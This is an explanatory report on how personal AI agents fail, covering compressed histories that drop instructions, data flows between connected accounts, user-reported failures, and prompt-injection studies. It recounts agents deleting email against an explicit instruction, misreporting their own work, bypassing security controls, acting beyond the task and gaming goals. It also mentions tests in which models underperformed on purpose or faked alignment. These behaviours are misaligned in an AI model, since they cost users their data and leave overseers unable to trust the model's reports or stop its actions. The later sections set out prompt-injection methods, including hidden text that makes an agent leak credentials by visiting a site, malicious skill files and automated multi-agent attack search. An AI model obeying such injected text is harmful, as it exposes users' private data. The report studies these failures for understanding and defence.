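A summary can leave out an instruction. Suppose the user had told the agent, in the middle of some remarks about parking, not to write to Tom until the user and Tom had talked. The summary might accurately record a dinner for six on Friday, a $300 limit, a booked table and invitations still to send, but omit the instruction about Tom. The agent would then write to him. It could not notice the omission unless it went back to a saved copy of the conversation. The user's screen might still show the original message, so the user could reasonably think the agent was taking it into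 account.

To limit the loss, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compression begins. This works only if the model recognises the remark about Tom as important. The instruction is safer in a file that the harness adds to the context on every turn, although the agent can edit that file. An access token that doesn't allow sending mail is safer still, because it blocks sending whatever the context contains.

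Agents can also keep their histories short by dividing up the work. The main agent hands part of the task to a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with its own context, and gets back a short result. A sub-agent might read twelve menus and return three restaurants. But it may have only the information the main agent passed on, so if the handover left out Priya's allergy, it could recommend a satay restaurant. Users often see only the main conversation, which makes this kind of mistake hard to trace.

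Some people also run several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week. These users are unlikely to follow every step each agent takes.

### The user's computer or the provider's

Shapira and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, credentials and services on that computer. It could find the guest list from last year's party without asking where to look, but it could also delete the list. To avoid this risk, the researchers gave each agent a virtual machine in the cloud, so that an owner could grant access one service at a time.

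Muse and Dots run on cloud computers, so a bad command is more likely to damage the agent's own workspace than personal files such as family photos. But the user has to trust the provider with more. For every service a person connects to Muse, Meta stores the data and credentials on the agent's cloud machine. A local agent keeps these on the user's computer, but it still sends the context to the language model's provider at each step unless the model also runs on that computer.

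The choice of computer has much less effect on what happens in connected accounts. An invitation sent to the wrong Sam still arrives, whether the agent runs on a laptop or in a data centre. Users can also give up some of the separation between the agent's computer and their own. TechSpot reports that they can inspect their Dot's computer and can also give the Dot access to their own laptop, which puts local files within its reach again.

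### What several accounts allow together

Muse needs to connect to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps to do its work, according to SiliconANGLE. Each connection may look reasonable on its own, but together they allow actions that no single one does. Suppose a user connects a mailbox containing a medical letter and an account that can post to a public web page. Neither connection is enough to put the letter online, but an agent with both could do it in two tool calls. The user approved each connection separately, and probably neither consent screen covered the combination.

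The number of ways information can move between services grows quickly as an agent gains access to more of them. An agent that can read from and write to each of *k* services can move information directly from any of them to any of the other *k* − 1, which makes *k*(*k* − 1) possible flows. Two services allow 2 flows, five allow 20 and ten allow 90.

The dinner needs very few of these flows. Suppose the user has connected a calendar, a mailbox, a folder of notes, a reservation site and a public web page. The agent has to give the reservation site the free evening from the calendar and Priya's allergy from the notes, then copy the booking details into the calendar and the emailed invitations. That makes 4 flows out of 20, but the agent can also use the other 16, including the one from the mailbox to the public page.

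Narrower scopes greatly reduce the number of flows between services. If the agent can read all five services but write to only one, 4 flows remain. Making just the web page read-only would remove the 4 flows into it, along with the risk to the medical letter. Disconnecting a service later is less thorough, because the agent may already have copied facts from it into memory.

The formula counts routes but does not measure how likely or harmful each one is. A route that the task requires can also carry information that should not be sent. TechSpot describes a case in which Muse told someone on Facebook Marketplace where its user lived and asked them to come over, without the user's agreement. An agent that sells things for its user has to write to buyers, so blocking messages to them would have kept it from doing the task. A safeguard therefore has to check the contents of the messages, which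 is one reason Meta has a separate agent, the Sentinel, check what Muse sends out.

### How errors add up over many steps

The calculation that gave about 82% for a ten-step errand works for any length. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, an errand of 50 steps succeeds about 61% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
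|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Going from 99% to 99.9% may not sound like much, but over 50 steps it cuts the failure rate from 39% to 5%.

These figures are only a rough guide, mainly because agents recover from many of their errors. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes. Only 0.2% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the 50-step errand succeeds about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, attributes models' growing ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

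To recover from a mistake, an agent needs some sign that it has made one and a way to undo it. When a form rejects a phone number, the agent has both. When the agent emails an invitation to the wrong person, the mail server accepts the message without reporting an error, and the agent cannot take it back. A task with fifty searches may therefore be safer than one with five sent messages.

### How long a task agents can finish

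METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent runs. Most reports use the 50% horizon. In METR's 2025 paper, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

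Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Most people would want a delegated task to succeed much more than half the time. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same chance of a fatal error in every hour of work, which is the *p*^*n* calculation with hours in place of steps. It would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about six hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. In practice, difficulty is less regular. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for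 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily, so going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger advance than going from three minutes to 30.

Figures from OpenAI's staff are closer to everyday delegation because they cover work that people actually handed over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole increase. Success rates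 also differed greatly by kind of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These rates look low given a time horizon of a work week. One likely reason is that test tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, while a colleague's request often has neither. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. For example, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, also gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

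Even so, people are delegating longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A person could probably arrange a dinner for six in an hour. But the time horizons come mostly from software tasks with answers that a program can check, unlike the choice of the right restaurant for these six people.

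## How agents depart from what the user wanted when nobody is attacking

An agent can carry out every step of the dinner errand correctly and still arrange an evening the user did not want. The request did not mention the cuisine, the neighbourhood or the tone of the invitations. People leave such details out because specifying them all would take about as long as making the booking themselves. The agent has to fill the gaps from its saved notes or with whatever seems typical.

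Some of the missing details concern what the agent must not do. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "side constraint" for an instruction that governs how to do a task without being part of its goal. If a user says, "Tell Sarah I'll be late, but show me the draft first," the goal is to inform Sarah and the side constraint is to show the user the draft before sending it. Users leave most of these constraints unstated. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy their inbox rarely adds that it must keep the tax receipts. If the agent guesses wrong, it usually gets no warning, because services don't check whether an action matches what the user wanted.

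Agents could ask users for clarification more often, but their training may discourage it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind suggest that a model's tendency to please people and follow instructions can make it reluctant to challenge a request. They use a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the orders a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. For current models, they argue, this zone includes nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. An ambiguous request to clear out old email looks harmless, so the agent carries it out without asking what the user meant.

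### What economics can and cannot explain

Economists have studied delegation between people for decades as the principal-agent problem. The principal asks the agent to do something, but the agent knows things the principal cannot easily find out. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe two forms of the problem, hidden information and hidden action. With hidden information, one side knows a relevant fact before the deal, as the seller of a used car knows its defects. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does after the deal. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal wanted and what happened.

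Their example of hidden action is a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard a miner works. A find is worth $2,000 and a failure $500. The miner has a two-thirds chance of a find if he works hard and a one-third chance if he slacks. On a fixed wage he gains nothing by working hard, so he slacks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000 minus the wage. If the owner instead pays $100 for each find, the miner works hard without being watched, and the expected profit rises to about $1,433 (two-thirds of $1,900 plus one-third of $500).

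Someone who delegates to an AI agent is in a similar position to the mine's owner, since most of the work happens out of sight. A bonus works on a miner who wants money and would rather not dig, but a language model has no use for $100. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article, also questions the other usual remedies. Monitoring may fail when an agent acts very fast or in unexpected ways, and it is unclear how a fine or a loss of reputation would work on software.

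The textbook problem also usually involves an agent with interests of its own. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite controlled tests in which models deliberately underperformed or pretended to share their trainers' aims. Rauba and colleagues put more weight on such evidence. Ordinary accidents can happen whoever is right. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, and that an information gap alone can lead a willing agent to do the wrong thing.

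With AI agents, that gap runs in both directions. The agent has a record of what it did, and the user knows which Sam is a friend. Economists have concentrated on cases where the agent knows more. Many of the failures below happen because the agent lacks a fact that the user has, and no reward or penalty would fix those.

### Which failures users report

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft and Georgia Tech gathered 163,487 posts that 82,951 people had written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for complaints about what they call delegation failures, in which an agent acting for someone departs from that person's expectations of how it should do the task. For example, an agent that falsely claims to have solved a programming problem counts as a delegation failure, but one that just can't solve it doesn't.

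The researchers drew up categories of failure from 120 posts, then had a language model search larger samples for kinds they had missed, which added six. Another model run labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the collection. When the researchers compared the labels with their own on 95 posts, about 95% of the model's labels were correct, but it had missed about a third of the failures. The 23 categories fall into seven groups.

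| Group | Share of instances | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%); using far more resources than the task needs (9.1%); stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%); departing from the expected or agreed plan (11.5%); planning work the user never asked for (1.8%); failing to adapt when circumstances change (0.5%) |
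| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its own actions (10.3%), the state of files or systems (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%); not asking before a consequential step (4.2%); bypassing a security control (1.3%); asking when it should have proceeded (1.2%); acting outside its assigned role (0.8%); using sub-agents beyond what the user allowed (0.6%) |
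| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Unwarranted confidence (3.6%); giving in to the user against the evidence (1.4%); excessive flattery or apology (1.3%); overrating its own work (0.5%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | A single category, such as marking support tickets resolved before customers confirm a fix |

These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to fail. People tend to post about things that are unusual or infuriating. The communities also focus heavily on programming, where a runaway agent can use up a paid allowance in an afternoon. Someone who uses an agent for email and shopping might see a quite different mix of problems.

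### Acting beyond the task

One Reddit user wanted an agent only to recommend changes to a piece of work, but the agent began rewriting sections of it. An agent can treat rewriting as a natural extension of the request, because a person who wants advice on a text usually wants a better text. But this user had wanted to decide what to change, and the agent made those decisions instead.

When an agent does more than it was asked, the user also has more to check. In the survey that Mittal and colleagues ran after the Reddit analysis, one participant described listing everything an agent had changed in some code, discarding all of it and redoing the small fix by hand. Programmers can do this because their tools keep earlier versions. But if the agent arranging the dinner also invites the guests' partners without being asked, the user can't undo the invitations by restoring an earlier version.

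### An inbox deleted without permission

The best-known case of an agent acting without asking first involves Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her X posts from February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut it down there. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent's history filled up and the harness compressed that history. During the compression, she wrote, "it lost my original instruction".

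The evidence for this case is a first-hand account by Yue, a specialist, with a screenshot of the agent's apology. The story embarrassed her, and her account is good enough to accept that the agent acted against her instruction, but the details are less certain. According to AIChief, TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly "attempted" to delete emails. Windows Central puts the loss at hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Axios wrote of files on Yue's Mac, but her own posts are about email.

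Yue diagnosed the cause herself and was not sure of all of it. She had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether compressing an agent's history could produce the same result. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had a mailbox and an instruction not to act until told to. They compressed the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. They ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds for each of five wordings of the message.

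The agent deleted nothing before compression in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost (about 37%). Repeating the instruction right after compression cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so a reminder is an imperfect safeguard. The results show that Yue's explanation is plausible, but they don't prove what happened on her computer.

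### Why summaries lose prohibitions

A summary written to help an agent continue will favour the goal, the progress so far and the next step. A rule about what to leave alone is easy to drop because the agent can keep working without it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 269 instructions that users had given before a compression in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what not to do or touch.

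An agent can often recover a forgotten feature by rereading the files it has written. A prohibition leaves nothing in the files, so the agent can't recover it once it is missing from the summary. The losses also build up, because each summary draws on the one before. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

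Estimates of the overall loss vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of side constraints on average, while Salle and colleagues found that they kept 81% of users' instructions. Wang's team mostly used smaller open models and inserted the constraints into long histories, many stitched together from unrelated conversations, so the models could easily treat each constraint as stray text. The 81% figure comes from real sessions and is probably closer to what users of a good coding agent experience, though it still means that each summary loses about one instruction in five.

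In the programming test, the agents that cheated had started before the first compression, while the rules were still in their context, so lost instructions don't explain every broken rule.

### False reports and runs that never end

The fourth most common complaint about agents in the Reddit collection is that they misreport their own actions. One user later discovered that an agent had not changed one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. The agent had written the new function, so a quick look would have seemed to confirm the report, but no part of the program used it. Agents can also understate what they are able to do. Another user's agent claimed it could not email anyone, although it had a Gmail connector.

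A false report of success does more harm than an ordinary failure because it removes the user's reason to check. If an agent reports that one file is unfinished, the user can fix it in minutes, but a user who believes the work is complete may build on it for weeks before finding the gap, and then has to work out which of the agent's other reports were true.

The most common complaint is that agents keep running without making progress. One user of the coding tool Cursor counted 64 apologies and 294 attempts by the agent to stop itself. If a model keeps generating text about stopping but never produces the output that makes the harness end the run, it can continue until the money runs out. A cap on steps or spending would end such a run, but would also cut off some slow tasks that were going well.

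Researchers have paid this failure little attention. Of the 17 survey participants who considered it, 11 had experienced it, yet Mittal and colleagues found only three papers proposing remedies, none of which tested agents working for a user. Researchers have not agreed on a name for it. Some papers call it an "infinite agentic loop" and others "semantic livelock". By contrast, leaks of sensitive information, which 1 of 14 participants had experienced, have benchmarks, a workshop and a conference track. A leak can do far more damage, which justifies some of the difference in attention.

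### Are the worst failures the hardest to notice?

Seventy-three frequent agent users took the survey in July and August 2026. When first asked to describe a failure from memory, only about half gave a specific case. Each person then read scenarios of about 150 words illustrating five of the 23 categories. For each category, they said whether they had experienced that kind of failure and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

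The scenarios reminded people of many experiences they had forgotten. Nobody had mentioned an agent's flattery or excessive apologies unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who read about this behavior had experienced it. How often a category appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation).

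Participants judged the more serious failures harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61. Bypassing a security control scored highest for seriousness, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing information at 4.14, while needless questions scored 1.93. A needless question appears on the screen, but an agent can switch off a security check without the user seeing anything. Participants also rated acting without permission and misreporting the agent's own work as serious and hard to notice.

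If this is right, users who judge an agent by the mistakes they have seen will tend to trust it too much. But the ratings measure what people expected after reading a scenario, and nobody tested whether they would have caught the failure. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the correlation. There is also a selection effect, because people can only report failures they noticed.

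The numbers for single categories are also rough, because only 14 to 17 people rated each one. Eleven of 17 people reported a runaway agent, so the true share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. The participants were also unusually expert. About 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, so people who have just connected an agent to their mailbox for the first time may notice less.

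### What a finished task costs the user

Suppose arranging the dinner by hand takes an hour. With an agent, the user spends five minutes on instructions and ten on checking, and one time in five spends another 90 minutes fixing mistakes. The average time is 5 + 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 33 minutes, so delegating saves 27. If repairs are necessary half the time, the average rises to 60 minutes and the saving disappears. These numbers are invented. Tests that score only whether an agent finished measure how often it fails, but not how long the user spends on instructions, checking and repairs. One Reddit user who supervised most of an agent's actions said the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

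Users may be uncomfortable with an action they would not have authorised, even if the agent does it well. Pochampally and An call this discomfort "delegation regret". The clearest case in their student experiment was an email to a professor, which OpenClaw sent without showing it to the students first. All 20 students said the missing confirmation was a risk. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks.

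One student admitted having told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review. The agent had followed the instruction literally, while the student had assumed that "send" included a last look, as it does when people write their own emails. In another task, the agent made a two-day schedule and saved an extra file in the student's folder. Finding the file surprised 8 of the 20 students and also led to regret.

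High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. Choosing the right version of a graded assignment had the highest stakes, but students felt little need for the agent to ask first, because it only identified the file and left the submission to them. The email was also rated the least successful task, at 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the discomfort may have been about its quality, which the experiment can't fully separate from discomfort about the agent not asking first.

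Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied a much larger group of OpenClaw users. They used a language model to label 73,093 first-person Reddit posts from January to April 2026 by something the writer cared about, such as autonomy, reliability or cost, and by whether the writer's experience had supported it. Experience supported what the writer cared about in 76% of posts about time and 68% of posts about how well the agent did a task, but in 35% of posts about money and computing resources and 29% of posts about the work of supervising the agent.

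Posts about supervision were mostly negative, whatever the writer cared about. The comparison with posts about results exaggerates the difference, though, because people seldom write about supervision unless it has become a nuisance, while a post about results could easily be positive or negative. The study also counts posts, so one person who complains often can appear many times. It is better evidence of what bothers people than of how much time they lose.

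The posts are most useful for showing problems that users had not expected. One person discovered that they were paying the rates of one of Anthropic's Sonnet models for 48 check-ins a day in which the agent only looked for scheduled work. Others found that an agent could end a run without finishing the work, because a cheap model might "quietly ship you a stub and move on", so they went back to checking everything themselves. After a failure, most users kept the agent but changed the model or gave it easier tasks.

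Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues were similarly forgiving. The programmer who threw away an agent's changes and redid the fix called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. The most common long-term remedy in the survey was giving the agent better instructions, which made up 36% of the measures people described. This takes little effort and is often sensible, but in a long task the new instruction can be left out of a summary, just as the old one was.

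### Will better models remove these failures?

Some of the evidence suggests that these failures come from weak models and will become rarer as models improve. Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of the instances on Reddit to 21%. Newer models also seem to keep rules better. In the test with three rules against cheating, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules from each summary, its successor GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

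Over the same 18 months, the share of complaints about stopping and resources, including runaway agents, rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people gave them longer tasks, which offer more opportunities to waste time and money. That is plausible, but the share would also rise if other kinds of complaint became rarer. Because nobody knows how many tasks these users delegated, the figures can't show whether runaway agents became more common per task. The figures also end before the launch of Muse and Dots.

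Some of the improvement may come from the harness instead of the model. Wang and colleagues built a component that copies users' constraints into a separate list and attaches the list to every summary. It kept more than 90% of the constraints without changing the model. If Yue's agent had worked this way, her instruction would probably still have been in its context. But the agent in the experiment sometimes deleted emails even after a reminder.

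Missing information is harder to fix. A better model will guess better what people usually want, and may notice that the user's contacts include two people called Sam. But if nothing in its context shows which Sam the user meant, it still has to guess or ask. Asking too much is a nuisance, but Reddit users complained more than three times as often about agents that should have asked and didn't.

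## How other people's messages and web pages can redirect an agent

The failures in Yue's inbox and in the Reddit complaints were accidental, but outsiders can also misdirect an agent on purpose. An agent that arranges a dinner reads restaurant websites, reviews and replies from guests, much of it written by strangers. Prompt injection happens when a third party places text in something an agent reads and the agent obeys it as an instruction. For example, a reply to the invitation might contain a sentence asking the agent to forward the user's recent mail to another address.

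An attacker can redirect an agent through an email or a review, without a password or access to the user's computer, because the agent itself fetches the text and already has permission to act.

### Why a model can mistake a stranger for its user

At each step, the harness gives the model one long stream of text that includes both the user's request and the restaurant's web page. Markers show where each part begins, but the model processes them in the same way as everything else, as text that influences what it produces next. It has to infer from context which instructions it should follow.

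Most software keeps instructions and data apart. A calendar program only displays the title of an event, so an event called "Delete everything" does nothing. But a model receives the title through the same channel as its instructions. Shapira and colleagues therefore call prompt injection a structural feature of these systems, which developers can't fix the way they would fix a bug. Training can still make a model far better at inferring who is in charge, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will get it right.

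An agent can't ignore everything strangers write, because it needs some of that text to run errands. If a restaurant's page says groups of six must book by phone, the user would want the agent to follow that instruction. A request on the same page for the guests' home addresses may look much the same. The difference is whether the request serves the user's purpose, which nothing in the text reliably indicates.

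### From a bad answer to stolen data

Prompt injection is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot without tools. Someone who pastes in a web page might get a biased summary because hidden text on the page makes the model praise a restaurant. An agent that reads the same page may also be able to open the user's mailbox and send emails, and hidden text could make it do so.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker puts instructions in an email or web page, telling the agent to send them the user's private data. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft. An agent that can't send anything out may still follow the attacker's instructions, but the attacker won't receive the data.

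The ways an agent can send data out are easy to overlook, because even opening a web page can pass information to the site's owner. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Hidden text in an online guide led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then leak them by visiting a malicious site in its browser.

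A personal agent often has all three capabilities from the first day. Connecting it to a mailbox can be enough, because old messages are private, anyone can send a new one, and the agent can reply. The dinner errand also needs all three, because the agent uses information about Priya's allergy, reads restaurants' pages and emails the guests.

An attacker can do damage inside an account even if the agent can't send data out of it. In one test scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and text in a marketing message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to look for the missing email and misses the deadline.

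### A public competition to break agents

That scenario comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reported the results of a public competition in March. The security company Gray Swan ran it with government AI institutes and several of the companies whose models were tested, and offered $40,000 in prizes. 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

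Participants wrote the text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a product review. An attack generally counted as successful only if it made the agent take a specific harmful action and kept the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates count only attacks that were also hidden, so they are lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but gave an innocent-looking reply in only about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in between 1% and 3% of attempts.

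The attackers could also read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Someone emailing a stranger's agent would usually know neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are to a single message, although a real attacker could send several messages and adapt to the replies.

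More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more, since attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though the two models had similar science scores.

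### Zero successes in a browser, many in coding

A few months later, a smaller test seemed to show that the problem had nearly gone away. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried known attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they worked through multi-step tasks on mock websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. Two of the 158 attacks succeeded, both in a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment. Saban excluded that task, which left 140 attacks, none of them successful.

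Zero successes in 140 episodes is consistent with a true success rate above zero. The 95% confidence interval extends to 2.6%, and if the true rate were 0.5%, 140 independent attacks would all fail about half the time (0.995^140 ≈ 0.50). The browser result is therefore compatible with the best result in the competition.

Saban also had to write the attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers, because researchers had often not released the text that worked best. Those papers reported success rates of 42% to 98%, mostly on older models, and some had used automated training to find unusual wording. Developers have probably trained newer models on attacks much like Saban's handwritten ones. Saban also tried one automated method that needed little compute. It failed in all 100 episodes, but Saban made only five tries at each combination of task and attack.

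The same two models did much worse as coding agents. Saban gave them malicious skill files, like those OpenClaw users download. The most effective handwritten method succeeded in 40 of 40 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 with GPT-5.4. The average success rate over all the methods tried on each model was 33% for Sonnet 4.6 and 67% for GPT-5.4. One likely reason is that developers have practised defending browsers more than skill files. A skill is also supposed to contain instructions, so finding them there is less suspicious. A low success rate for attacks through web pages is therefore a poor guide to the risk of installing a stranger's skill.

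### What a stronger attacker can do

By autumn 2026, leading models resisted nearly all the attacks in the older fixed tests, and attacks saved from the public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against some models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether the models had become safe or the tests had become too easy. They built an attacker out of 16 cooperating AI agents, which tried different texts, saw how the target responded, shared notes and improved on the most promising attempts. Together, the agents had up to 320 tries at each scenario.

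In the 100 scenarios, the attacker's goals were harmless and unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the attacker tried to make the agent record health readings. Because the actions aren't dangerous, a model can pass the test only by recognising that the request didn't come from the user.

The strongest attacker ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows the share of scenarios in which this attacker found at least one text that worked.

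| Model under attack | Beaten within 150 tries | Beaten within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was much harder to beat than the others, so training clearly helps. But the results depended heavily on which model the attacker used. An attacker running on any of the three older Gemini models beat Gemini 4 Argon in none of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries. An unchanged agent can therefore become easier to attack as attackers get access to better models.

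These figures would probably be lower for a finished product facing harmful requests. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models, and a model might refuse to steal a password even if it would record some health readings. In a separate test on 80 older scenarios, they left those defences on and used a weaker attacker against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The attacker succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 tries. The two tests differ too much to tell how much of the improvement came from the outside defences.

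### Why the results seem to conflict

The tests used different attackers and counted successful attacks differently. The competition's headline figure is the share of single attempts that worked, while Kurakin and colleagues counted a scenario as beaten if any of up to 320 attempts worked. The competition's figures are far higher when counted by scenario. People found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

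The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a test of its Beam model and ten others with one fixed message that posed as the user. The message succeeded in 0.0% to 0.2% of episodes with Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same three models that the DeepMind attacker beat in 99% of scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios, but most of the gap is probably because Reflection used one familiar message while the DeepMind attacker used hundreds of tailored ones.

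| Test | Attack | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Text written by competitors | One attempt | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Text written by competitors | One scenario, any number of attempts | 35% to 100% |
| Saban, browser tasks | Handwritten copies of known attacks | One episode | 0 of 140 |
| Saban, coding tasks | Best handwritten skill file | One episode | 79% and 100% |
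| Reflection | One fixed message | One episode | 0.0% to 0.2% for three models |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Automated search | One scenario, up to 320 tries | 99% for the same three models, 34% for Gemini 4 Argon |

Even a low success rate per attempt can be dangerous, because sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 200 attempts, and with a rate of 8.5%, it is about 83% after only 20.

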